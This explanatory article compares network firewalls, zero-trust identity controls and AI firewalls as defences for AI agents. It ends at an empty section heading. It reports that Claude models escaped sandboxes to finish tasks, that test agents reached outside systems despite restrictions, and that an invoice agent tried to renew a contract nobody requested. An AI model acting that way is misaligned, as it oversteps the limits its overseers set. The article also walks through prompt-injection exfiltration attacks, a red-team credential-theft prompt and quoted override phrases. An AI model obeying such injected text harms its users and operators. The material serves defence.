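# AI firewalls compared with network perimeters and identity-based access control

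## What are network perimeters, identity-based access control and AI firewalls?

Network perimeters, identity-based access control and AI firewalls are three ways of restricting what happens on an organisation's computer systems. A network perimeter is the boundary between the networks an organisation trusts and those it does not, and firewalls on that boundary restrict which machines may connect. Identity-based access control restricts actions according to who is requesting them. An AI firewall is software that inspects text or requests passing to or from an AI model. Perimeters and access control are decades old, while AI firewalls appeared when companies began building products on large language models.

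Organisations now use all three to protect AI agents. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system, and chooses its own steps towards a goal that a user sets. Companies give agents work that clerks used to do, and fraudsters write to the agents that handle money, as they do to clerks.

### What a network firewall inspects

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a header with addresses and a payload with the content. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) compares firewalls by how much of this traffic they can examine. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote the guide for federal agencies, but anyone may use it.

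A packet filter reads little more than a packet's header. It checks the packet's source, destination, protocol and direction, and usually its port, a number that identifies a service on a machine. Mail servers listen on port 25, for example, and web servers on port 80. A rule might be *allow traffic from any outside address to the mail server on port 25*. The filter ignores the packet's content and keeps no record of earlier packets. An attacker can therefore mark a packet as part of a conversation that never took place, and the filter has no record to check it against.

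A stateful firewall keeps that record in a state table, which has one row per connection showing its addresses, ports and current stage. In Scarfone and Hoffman's example, a machine inside the network at 192.168.1.100 tries to connect to an outside web server at 192.0.2.71 on port 80. The firewall checks the attempt against its rules and, if they permit it, adds a row marked "initiated". Once the two machines complete their opening exchange, the row changes to "established" and later packets of that connection may pass. A sample rule would be *let packets in to the office computers only if they belong to a connection that one of those computers opened*. The forged packet matches no row, so the firewall drops it.

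A web application firewall sits in front of a web server and reads the content of each request, including the values that visitors type into forms. A sample rule might be *reject any login request with a username longer than 100 characters*. Scarfone and Hoffman give a 1,000-character username as an example of suspicious input to an application firewall, the broader category that includes web application firewalls. Oversized input is an old way to make a badly written program misbehave.

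A firewall also needs a default for traffic that no rule mentions. Under default-deny, which Scarfone and Hoffman call "deny by default", the firewall blocks all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit. They note that organisations generally apply less stringent rules to outgoing traffic because their staff use a wide range of services on millions of outside machines. A rule on which outside destinations a machine or agent may contact is an egress control. Egress controls deserve more attention than they usually get when software inside the network might follow a stranger's instructions to send data out.

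An organisation can use firewalls inside its network as well as at the outer edge. For example, it might put one between itself and the internet and another around its accounting department, so that staff elsewhere cannot reach the accounting database. Even with internal firewalls, an attack from one internal machine on another may not pass through one, and a firewall cannot inspect encrypted content that it cannot decrypt. Scarfone and Hoffman wrote in 2009 that firewalls had become less effective because threats had moved from the lower layers of network traffic, which handle addresses and ports, towards applications.

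### How the perimeter lost its standing

The perimeter became the standard model of security in the 1990s, as companies connected their private networks to an internet that had grown beyond a small academic community. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, count the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that slowed down the entire internet in November 1988, among the early warnings. The firewall became the symbol of the response. By the early 2000s the model was under strain, and in 2003 a group of senior security managers at large corporations founded the Jericho Forum, named after the city whose walls fell, and campaigned for what they called de-perimeterisation.

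Bleech (2005) set out the Jericho Forum's case in *Visioning White Paper*. Businesses were sharing sensitive information with one another and outsourcing core processes, and wanted to do both over cheap open networks. Security tools, however, were still designed on the assumption that an organisation owned and controlled the infrastructure it used, and that every individual belonged to an organisation. Under the Forum's eleven "commandments" of May 2007, boundary firewalls might continue to provide basic protection, but individual systems and data would have to be capable of protecting themselves. The Forum added that an asset is generally easier to protect the closer the protection is to it.

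In October 2013 the Forum announced that it would disband, and Dobson and Hietala (2013) declared de-perimeterisation an established "fact". This is weak evidence, because the campaign was judging its own success. Spencer and Pizio also caution that the defenders of the perimeter were less naive than later accounts suggested, and that a US military project called Black Core was also working toward de-perimeterisation at the time.

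Google's experience is better evidence. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) explains that an attacker who breaches the perimeter has relatively easy access to the privileged network behind it. Google therefore decided to do without a privileged internal network and move its corporate applications to the internet. In the system described in *BeyondCorp Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016), each application or service has a minimum trust tier. Software rates every device by its condition, for example whether its disk is encrypted and its security patches are recent, and a central engine grants or denies each request for access. A request gets no extra trust for coming from a particular network. In the paper's example of a catering company, a delivery crew needs only a low tier to look up the address of a wedding and doesn't need access to the billing system.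 Google made the switch gradually, and its first access policy copied the existing perimeter rules. Google now reports that most of its employees use the system every day.

By then the idea had another name, zero trust, which John Kindervag coined while at the research firm Forrester. Under zero trust, a request is not trusted because of where it comes from on the network, so each request for access needs its own check. NIST's reference text, *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), tells organisations to plan as if an attacker were already on the network. Its design separates a policy decision point, which grants or refuses access, from a policy enforcement point, which sits in the path of the request and opens or closes the connection. It compares the space behind the enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has cleared security is treated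 as trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to the resource. Rose and colleagues still expect most organisations to combine zero trust with perimeter defence, so firewalls remain in use but are no longer the only control on access.

### Who is asking, and what may they do?

When network location no longer counts, access decisions have to depend on identity, which involves two separate functions. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation establishes whether that party may have what it asks for. Logging in to a bank's website is authentication, and the site's refusal to show a customer someone else's account is authorisation. Google's system separates the two. Every device carries a certificate that identifies it, but Osborn and colleagues stress that the certificate alone is not sufficient to gain access.

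A *principal* is the person, service or agent on whose behalf a system authorises an action. Rose and colleagues, who use the term "subject", include applications and other non-human entities. A *credential*, such as a password, certificate or token, is what a principal presents to prove its identity, so anyone who steals a password can impersonate its owner. A token is a string of characters that a system issues and later accepts as proof of identity.

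*Authority* is the set of resources a principal may reach and the effects it may produce. A principal can also pass part of its authority to someone else, which is called *delegation*. For example, an employee delegates authority by letting an agent pay invoices. Infosecurity Magazine lists delegation among the principles for digital identity that the Jericho Forum published.

Least privilege means that a principal holds only the authority its current task needs. This is harder to apply to agents than it sounds. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else on the site. A phone app's developer can settle the list of permissions in advance because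 the app performs the same few tasks every day. With an agent, nobody knows the right list until the user states the task, and the next task may need a different one.

### What an agent does, step by step

Christodorescu and colleagues describe agents as models that act for users by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. A program around the model assembles the *context*, all the text the model will work from. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the user's task, a description of each tool and a record of what has happened so far.
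2. The model takes the context as input and produces text. This is either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields, such as the recipient and wording of an email.
3. A program outside the model carries out the call. It uses credentials that need never appear in the context.
4. That program adds the result to the context. If the call was a search of a mailbox, the result is the text of the emails it found.
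5. The model runs again on the longer context, and the loop continues until it produces an answer or the program stops it.

An agent's *internal logic* is the process that turns the text in its context into a plan and tool calls. No programmer wrote the plan in advance. An outsider can influence this process at step 4, because the outsider's text enters the same context as the user's task, and models cannot reliably treat the task as instructions and the outsider's text as only information.

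Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the model's input, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules on refunds. It is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email. The attacker then needs no access to the agent, and the user may never see the text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for instructions from a third party, and compares them to phishing. It also advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", since these make it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the model.

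Instructions in content are not always hostile, which makes the problem harder. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise one issue, finds that it depends on another, and summarises both. The agent has changed its task because of something it read, and the user is better off. They distinguish this from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Both are matters of degree, and an agent often has little information about where the text came from.

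### What an AI firewall is

An AI firewall is software that inspects text or tool calls passing to or from a model or agent and allows, alters or blocks them. It can check new text before it enters the context, or a tool call before the outside program carries it out. Its decision usually comes from a trained classifier or a second model, so it is an estimate and is sometimes wrong.

An AI firewall is named for the AI system it protects and need not use AI itself. Software that compared every prompt with a fixed list of forbidden phrases would be an AI firewall even without any machine learning, though probably a poor one. The term is easily confused with network firewalls that use machine learning, for instance to detect unusual traffic. Such a product is still a network firewall, because it decides which packets and connections to allow and only uses machine learning to help it do so.

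Scarfone and Hoffman made a similar distinction in 2009. Their guide excludes products called "firewalls" that mainly examine application content, such as email firewalls that block suspicious messages. AI firewalls are more like these products than like packet filters. Not everyone uses the label "AI firewall". OpenAI runs automated systems that scan for prompt injections and block them in real time. These fit the definition, but OpenAI classifies them as "monitoring".

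### The accounts assistant

A hypothetical company has a few hundred suppliers and an agent, the accounts assistant, that handles their invoices. The assistant has four tools, which let it read the invoices mailbox, look up a supplier's record (including the bank account on file), send replies and submit payments. Each payment specifies the supplier, the amount and the account number that will receive the money. The assistant cannot edit supplier records, but it can send a supplier's payment to a different account by entering another number in the payment.

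The assistant has its own account on the company's systems, with separate tokens for the mailbox, the supplier records (read-only) and the payment system. Many real arrangements are less tidy. The security chief of Human Security, a vendor, complains in IT Brew's *Does the agentic era signal the end of cybersecurity perimeters?* that many back-end systems treat an agent's connection just like a user's. Here the payment system recognises the assistant and accepts up to £10,000 per payment from it; a member of staff must approve anything larger. The assistant runs on a server inside the company's network. The supplier records and the payment system sit behind an inner firewall around the accounts department, which lets the assistant's server through. Each morning a clerk asks the assistant to deal with the day's supplier mail and pay the invoices that are due.

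An attacker takes over the mailbox of a packaging supplier to whom the company owes £8,400, and emails the company from the supplier's genuine address. The attacker writes that the supplier has moved to another bank and gives a new account number. The email also tells any automated system handling it to change the supplier's bank details, pay the open invoice to the new account today without checking the record on file, and confirm by reply. This is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions reach the assistant inside the mail that the clerk has told it to deal with.

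Each control handles this email differently. The network perimeter checks whether the sending machine may connect to the company's mail server and, later, whether the assistant's server may connect to the payment system. Identity-based access control checks whether the payment request carries the assistant's valid credential and stays within the assistant's authority, including the £10,000 limit. An AI firewall checks whether the wording of the email, or the payment request that follows from it, looks like an attack.

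## Why does a network perimeter not protect an agent's internal logic?

The attacker's email to the accounts assistant breaks no firewall rule, and neither does the payment it asks for. Nothing has gone wrong with the firewall. The argument that a perimeter cannot protect an agent's internal logic has four premises:

1. A perimeter judges traffic by its endpoints and protocols, and at most by the form of a request.
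2. Hostile instructions arrive over a channel that the perimeter has to permit.
3. The model enforces no boundary between instructions and data.
4. The harmful action leaves over a permitted channel, with valid credentials.

If all four conditions hold, the perimeter can't distinguish a manipulated agent from one doing its job, because everything it examines is the same in both cases. If any condition is false, the argument fails. For example, if the attacker needs the assistant to open a connection that the firewall forbids, the firewall stops the attack even if the email has given the attacker full control of the assistant's plan.

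### The hostile email at the firewall

The outer firewall handles the email as a connection from the packaging supplier's mail server to port 25 on the company's own. The attacker took over a genuine mailbox, so the email comes from the server that always delivers this supplier's mail. A firewall that reads content can block the email only if it breaks a rule. Rules like the one against 1,000-character usernames catch malformed input, but this email is a short, grammatical business letter. Many companies also scan mail for malicious links and attachments, but this email has neither. A filter that tried to judge whether the email's request was legitimate would be acting as an AI firewall.

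The company can't close the channel, because the assistant's job is to read supplier mail. Vetting the software that fetches the mail doesn't help much either. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account Anthropic published in May 2026, gives the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub. The connector can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned document into the model's context.

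Suppose the assistant obeys the email. Its server sends the payment system a request for £8,400. The inner firewall has a rule that permits this connection, and the request carries the assistant's own token. The attacker's bank account is a number in one field of the request, not a network destination, and the money leaves over the payment system's usual link to the bank. A list of approved network destinations therefore doesn't stop the payment, however short the list is.

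An agent can make a permitted payment that nobody wanted even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. Nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract, but the supplier and the amount may both be within the rules, and a firewall would treat the renewal like any other payment.

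### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Of the four claims, the one about the model is the least familiar to people who secure ordinary software, and many of them think they have met the problem before. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that the resemblance between the two is dangerous. The NCSC is the government body that advises British organisations on security.

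SQL is the language in which programs query databases. Imagine that the company's staff search the supplier records through a web page, and that the page builds each query by pasting the typed name into a line of SQL:

`SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Acme'`

Someone who types `Acme' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every supplier. The database treats part of the typed text as an instruction, although all of it was meant to be data.

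Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database interprets the query before it receives the name. It then only compares the name with those on file. If someone tries the same trick, the database searches for a supplier called `Acme' OR '1'='1` and finds none. Rewording the input doesn't get round this, because the database never interprets the name as SQL.

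A model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The assistant's whole context, including the supplier's email, is one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". A developer can make attacks harder by wrapping the email in tags that mark it as outside content. But the tags are also tokens in that sequence, so they change what the model is likely to write next but can't rule out any output.

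Even a perfect label would leave a problem that databases don't have. The programmer who writes a parameterised query decides in advance what the typed value can affect. The assistant has no such fixed plan, and the supplier's email has to affect what it does, because the email contains the invoice number, the amount and perhaps a genuine request to delay payment for a week.

David C lists the remedies that researchers are working on: detecting injection attempts, training models to prioritize real instructions, and marking data as data. He argues that they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't contain it. He bases this on how models are built and reports no measurements. Anthropic reports that a recent model resists nearly all single injection attempts on one benchmark. This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute David C's premise, because a model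 can usually resist injections without enforcing the distinction. Anthropic likewise says that training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is capable of doing.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that outsiders may always be able to talk into misusing it. Designers should assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call, and should put fixed limits outside the model. He also cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, once the accounts assistant opened a supplier's email, it could do only what the supplier could, so it could file an invoice but not pay one. That would stop the attack, but it would also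 keep the assistant from doing half of its job the way the company set it up.

He is pessimistic partly because SQL injection, an easier problem with a complete technical fix, went away so slowly. The attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and it took about a decade of leaks before better defaults made them rare.

### Files that left through an approved domain

One response is to let the hostile text in and control what gets out. An egress allowlist does this by blocking every destination not on the list, and it's usually separate from the company's firewall. Anthropic's documentation for its desktop app describes the two as independent boundaries. The corporate firewall limits what the device can reach, and a stricter allowlist limits what the agent's web-fetching and command-line tools can reach.

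Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, had an allowlist of this kind when it was released as a research preview in January 2026. It ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files, and could access only the folder the user had chosen to share. The allowlist had to include the address of Anthropic's API, the interface programs use to access the company's services, because Cowork can't work without it.

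Two days after the release, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could get files out. According to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's shared folder contains hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions. It opens other files in the folder and uploads them through Anthropic's file-storage service, using the attacker's key. The proxy that checks outgoing traffic allows the upload because the destination is on the list of allowed destinations. The files then arrive in the attacker's account.

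Anthropic writes, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." The company concluded that it had been wrong to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a "capability grant", which gives the agent every function that anyone can reach at that domain. Approving the API so that Claude could run also approved uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

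Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept all traffic to its API. This proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects a request with the attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the agent's behalf. The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

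The repaired control still checks the request's destination, but it now also checks whose credential the request carries, which makes it partly an identity check. *AI Agent Security Reaches a Turning Point*, on the trade site SecurityInfoWatch, generalises from this case that companies should limit the functions an agent can call as well as the domains it can contact.

Anthropic lists the case among risks it had missed, but PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* attributes it to isolation flaws in Claude's code-execution environment that were known but unresolved when Cowork came out. If PromptArmor is right, Anthropic could have learned the lesson about allowlists before the release.

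The accounts assistant could easily have the same weakness. Suppose some suppliers share invoices through a commercial file-sharing service, and the company adds that service to the assistant's allowlist. Anyone can open an account there, including the attacker, and all customers share the same network address. The entry meant for collecting invoices would also allow the assistant to upload the supplier records to the attacker's account.

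Allowlists have other gaps. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry data. An agent that fetches a page sends the full address to the site, so an attacker who gets the agent to add a bank account number to the address can read the number in the site's logs. An allowlist that lets an agent read a website therefore also lets it send the site short messages. OpenAI tries to detect when an address would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation, and then either blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the allowlist in its desktop app also doesn't apply to web searches that run on the model provider's servers, because that traffic doesn't start from the user's machine.

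### Has the perimeter dissolved?

Some commentators go much further than the four premises. TechTarget's *Wake up to machine-speed AI threats* says the traditional network perimeter "completely evaporates" once an agent can make independent decisions. According to the headline of an SC Media column by David Mytton, chief executive of the security vendor Arcjet, AI agents have broken the security perimeter.

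Mytton's text is more careful than the headline. He correctly says that a firewall cannot determine whether an agent should have combined two pieces of customer data, but he adds that network controls still matter. TechTarget's article recommends splitting an organisation's databases by department so that agents have no path from one to another. This separation is a boundary, so the advice implies that boundaries still work.

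An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 is hard to reconcile with the strong claim. A researcher on the company's internal red team, which attacks Anthropic's own systems to find weaknesses, emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's ordinary request to run something. The email included a prompt to paste into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on the user's own computer. Most of the prompt was routine setup work, but it also included instructions to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials file, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 runs of the prompt, Claude sent the credentials out 24 times.

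Anthropic argues that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped this. Its defences inside the model compare the agent's actions with what the user wants, and here the user had typed the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. An egress control blocks the outgoing request regardless of intent, and a file-system limit keeps the agent from reaching the credentials file.

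The 24 out of 25 figure measures how reliably one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails. Anthropic also gives no result for the same prompt with the limits switched on, so its claim about them is an inference, though a safe one. The word "only" seems a little strong, since short-lived credentials could also have helped. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (Anthropic, 2026) recommends replacing long-lived secrets with tokens that soon expire, and a stolen credential would have been nearly useless if it had expired before the attacker used it. Of the two limits Anthropic names, the one on files is more dependable, because an agent can't leak a file it can't open, whereas a clever attacker might have found an approved domain to send the credentials through, as in the Cowork case.

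After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read that chat. The team then added a distinctive string of characters to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Egress control would help the accounts assistant in much the same way. If the hostile email had asked it to post the full list of suppliers and their bank accounts to a web address, a firewall could have blocked the transfer by letting the assistant's server contact only the mail server, the supplier records, the payment system and the model's provider. The attacker could then try having the assistant email the list instead. Mail is a permitted channel, so the company would also need a rule on who may receive the assistant's messages, ideally enforced by the mail system. The perimeter still blocks most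 routes out of the network, but it can't prevent misuse of the ones the assistant needs for its work.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an enclosed environment where a program can run without reaching the rest of the machine or network. It is in effect a small perimeter around a single agent. Anthropic uses three kinds and chooses between them based on what the agent needs to access and who is supervising it.

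On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code for users in a container on Anthropic's servers, which starts with no access to the user's files and disappears after the session. Claude Code needs the developer's own files, so Anthropic gave it a sandbox that relies on operating system features. The agent can read files and can write inside its working folder, but it has no network access by default. Under those settings, Claude could presumably still have read the credentials file in the February exercise, but the attempt to send it out would have failed. Anthropic says this sandbox cut the agent's permission requests by 84%, so containment also has benefits other than security.

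Anthropic gave Cowork the virtual machine because most of its users are office workers, and the company didn't think it reasonable to ask them to judge commands written for programmers. The user's passwords and keys stay in the host computer's store and never enter the virtual machine. The user or an administrator can make a shared folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

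A sandbox only restrains what runs inside it. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, so a fault at startup left users with a product that didn't respond. Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. According to Anthropic's support pages, the conversation, file access in connected folders and web fetches in local Cowork sessions run directly on the device under the application's own permission system. Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines any code the agent runs. But ordinary application software now enforces some limits that the virtual machine used to enforce. In Anthropic's experience, hypervisors, the mature software that runs virtual machines, have held up, and the failures have been in the parts it wrote itself.

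A sandbox can also fail because of timing. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker's code run before the user agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project containing a settings file, and Claude Code ran a command from that file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays reading such files until the user has answered.

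An agent may also try to bypass its restrictions even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached outside systems despite restrictions on their network access.

### Microsegmentation

A sandbox encloses the agent, and microsegmentation divides up the network around it. The company's inner firewall surrounds the whole accounts department, but microsegmentation separates each server or even each running program, and blocks traffic between them unless a rule allows it (default-deny). This matters for agents, according to *Using Microsegmentation to Contain Autonomous AI Agents* (Abrams, 2026), because an agent that has read a hostile email is already inside the perimeter. Its traffic looks like normal internal traffic, so older firewalls will let it move from machine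 to machine.

In the version Abrams describes, a rule names the program that may connect, and that program proves its identity cryptographically. The rule doesn't rely on a network address, which an attacker could fake. The payment system could then accept connections from the assistant's payment program and refuse them from any other program on the same server. If an attacker tricked the assistant into running new code, that code couldn't connect to the payment system.

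Abrams, who markets Akamai's segmentation product, calls this precision a "silver bullet" against tool chaining, in which an attacker gets an agent to combine two legitimate tools for a harmful purpose. His example is an agent that pulls customer records with one tool and emails them out with another. He recommends separating environments that can send data out from those that store it. That works when the agent doesn't need both, but the accounts assistant does, because it reads supplier records and writes to suppliers all day. Segmentation wouldn't stop its hostile payment, which would come from the right program over the right connection. Anthropic rates segmentation lower than Abrams does, as a backstop for limiting damage once something has gone wrong. It prefers that each service accept connections only from callers named in its policy, which in practice is close to what Abrams is selling.

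### Impossible or merely tedious

In *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), Anthropic introduces its guide for companies that deploy agents. The guide proposes a test for any security control, quoted in the newsletter post *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*: "Does this make the attack impossible, or just tedious?"

Anthropic had explained a month earlier that many security measures work by making attacks tedious. Limits on password attempts, services on unusual ports and extra machines between the attacker and the target all add work, and human attackers get bored or run out of time. An attacker who uses AI agents can get through these steps. Anthropic therefore prefers controls that hold no matter how persistent the attacker is, such as tying credentials to a physical device, making tokens expire, and removing network paths.

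*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* doubts that patience is unlimited, since running agents costs money and its author keeps hitting usage limits. This is a fair correction, but its importance depends on the target. A few pounds of computing will not deter someone who hopes to collect £8,400, though it might protect a system with little worth stealing. The test also leaves out the time that friction gives defenders to notice an attack.

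The test gives mixed results for the accounts assistant. If no network path runs from the assistant's server to the payroll database, no email can get the assistant to read payroll records over the network. The £10,000 limit makes a single fraudulent payment of £30,000 impossible without a member of staff, but splitting it into three payments of £10,000 is only tedious. A filter that rejects emails containing known attack phrases makes an attack tedious at best because, as David C notes, an attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

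None of these controls affects the £8,400 payment. The company could make the payment impossible by removing the path from the assistant to the payment system, but then the assistant couldn't pay anyone. Removing paths works well for blocking actions an agent doesn't need to take.

### What isolation hides

Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers to check running programs for signs of an attack. When companies evaluated Anthropic's Cowork, their security teams asked why EDR software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The isolation that contains Claude also blocks the EDR software, which can detect only a single process and not what happens within it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

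How much a company loses by this is debatable. Abrams thinks EDR software would probably miss a manipulated agent anyway, because the agent uses trusted programs and valid credentials and installs no malware. Anthropic similarly says that once a poisoned document has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows a successful, authorised request. The loss is clearer in ordinary security work, such as spotting conventional malware in the virtual machine. Some companies also have to show auditors that they monitor every machine, and Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to discuss this requirement early.

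## How does an AI firewall differ from a network firewall?

Firewalls and sandboxes limit which systems the accounts assistant can reach, but they don't check whether a supplier's email is meant to take control of it. An AI firewall tries to do this, usually by estimating the purpose of the text, whereas a network firewall checks whether traffic matches a rule.

### One message through the filter

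Suppose the company puts an AI firewall between the mailbox and the assistant's context. When the assistant's mailbox tool returns the attacker's email, the firewall intercepts it before it enters the context.

The firewall then has to extract the text. An email can carry the same message twice, as plain text and as HTML, along with quoted replies and attachments. If the filter skips a part that the model later reads, that part goes unchecked. Web traffic poses the same problem. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) explains that a prompt can be anywhere in a web request. Most model providers keep it in a field called `messages`, but a property valuation tool might use `property_description`. When Cloudflare's filter doesn't recognise the format, it scans the entire request. This can cause false alarms, for example when the personal data detector flags a customer's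 name in a field that never reaches a model.

Next, one or more detectors classify the text. The simplest is a regular expression, a fixed pattern of characters, which can find a full card number. Cloudflare (2025) gives the example of a customer who mentions booking a flight with a Chase card ending in 1111. A regular expression misses this because the sentence reveals the bank and part of the number, but not in the format of a card number. Cloudflare therefore adds a model that recognises personal details from context. Prompt injection has no standard format, so its detector is usually a trained classifier that scores the text.

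The firewall compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall*, the instructions for an open-source AI firewall, gives the example of a message that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and output its system prompt. The message scores 0.95, so the firewall blocks it. A firewall can also allow a message, redact details such as a bank account number, or rewrite the message by deleting the suspicious sentences.

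Redacting and rewriting preserve the useful parts of a message, such as the invoice number in a supplier's email. Few designs are this precise. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 papers on defences and found only six that work on segments of text or smaller units.

### What moving the threshold does

Let *s*(*x*) be the score of message *x*, from 0 for harmless to 1 for an attack, and let *t* be the threshold. The rule is:

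*Block x if s(x) ≥ t. Otherwise allow x.*

The choice of *t* determines two error rates:

- False alarm rate = the share of harmless messages with *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*
- Miss rate = the share of attacks with *s*(*x*) < *t*

Lowering *t* blocks more of everything, so the miss rate falls or stays the same and the false alarm rate rises or stays the same. Here are four emails with invented scores:

| Email | Score | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.6 | *t* = 0.3 |
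|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 0.05 | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| The attacker's email about the new bank account | 0.45 | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks | 0.65 | Allow | Block | Block |
| Crude attack ("ignore your instructions") | 0.95 | Block | Block | Block |

No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the genuine notice scores higher than the attacker's email. The company would need a better detector or more information than the text contains.

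Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a scale that runs the other way, from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely attacks. A rule blocks messages that score below a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold blocks more messages. Cloudflare calls a threshold of 20 conservative and one of 50 strict. It advises customers to log messages that score below about 40 at first, and to start blocking only after reviewing what the rule catches.

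To compare detectors fairly, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, set each detector's threshold at the point where false alarms reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%. A company has to choose its own figure, taking into account that an agent goes through the filter many times. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a task with 20 checks has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false alarm. A false alarm rate that is tolerable for a chatbot may therefore be too high for an agent.

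### A filter in front of the model

In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* (2024), Molteni explains why model traffic is harder to filter by comparing it with a banking application. The bank's interface accepts a fixed set of operations, such as `GET /balance` and `POST /transfer`, and the bank can secure each one. A language model accepts anything a person can write, so nobody can list the permitted requests. It may also answer the same prompt differently each time.

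Molteni also notes that a bank's program is separate from its database. Customers can reach the data only through the defined operations, so guarding those operations also guards the data. A model's training data, however, becomes part of the model. This matters for a chatbot trained on company documents, but less for the accounts assistant, whose supplier records stay in a database behind a read-only tool. The assistant's main problem is that instructions and data share a context, as David C describes.

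Molteni calls the product an advanced web application firewall. The two are closely alike, since both sit in front of an application and read the content of each request. Cloudflare attaches the detectors' results to the request, and customers use them in the same rule builder they use for other web traffic. A rule can combine several signals, for example by blocking a request that resembles an injection and probably comes from a bot. Radwan and Deschamps note in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that Cloudflare's existing products for detecting bots and web attacks follow the same scoring pattern.

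The analogy is weaker in two respects. A web application firewall can often rely on a definition of acceptable input, such as a transfer amount that must be a number, but a paragraph of English has no such definition. The application behind the web firewall may also have a complete defence of its own. Parameterised queries make an SQL injection harmless even if the firewall misses it, whereas a missed prompt injection reaches a model that may follow its instructions.

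Cloudflare has to find model traffic before filtering it, since many applications that use a model do not look like chatbots. It found that 80% of the model endpoints it had identified delivered their answers slower than 4 kilobytes per second. Other programs, such as invoice generators, also responded slowly, but their responses varied less in size. Cloudflare had used speed and variation in size to label about 30,000 endpoints by March 2025.

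Cloudflare's Firewall for AI became generally available in March 2026 under the name AI Security for Apps. According to the August 2026 version of Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, it scans incoming requests to labelled endpoints and handles only requests in JSON, a common data format. Enterprise customers can pay extra for injection scores, which cover only the model's input. Cloudflare has offered separate rules for finding sensitive data in responses, while Akamai's competing product, *Firewall for AI*, inspects both prompts and responses.

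A filter in this position can check the user's prompt and information about the sender, such as whether the same address has been probing the login page, but not the agent's later actions. For the accounts assistant, it would receive only the clerk's harmless request to deal with the day's mail, because the hostile email arrives through the mailbox tool. The company could instead put the filter directly in front of the model's own interface. The email would then pass through the filter, but as part of a long context that also contains genuine instructions from the operator and the clerk.

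### Filters inside the agent's loop

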